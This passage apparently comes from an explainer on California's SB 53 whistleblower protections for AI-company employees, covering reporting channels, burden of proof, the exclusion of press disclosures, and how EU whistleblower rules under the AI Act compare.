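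Employees often know about incidents that auditors would miss. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they speak up because they reasonably believe that their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or is breaking the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

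However, these protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. An employee who told a newspaper that OpenAI had known about the wiki posts for weeks could not rely on them. The attorney general will publish information about employees' reports each year from 2027, but without names. EU law protects workers more broadly. Its whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and they can protect a worker who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, normally within three months. Companies can fairly object that an employee may misunderstand an incident or reveal a flaw that attackers could use. Letting the authorities act first reduces both risks, and the authorities know that the worker may go public if they do nothing.
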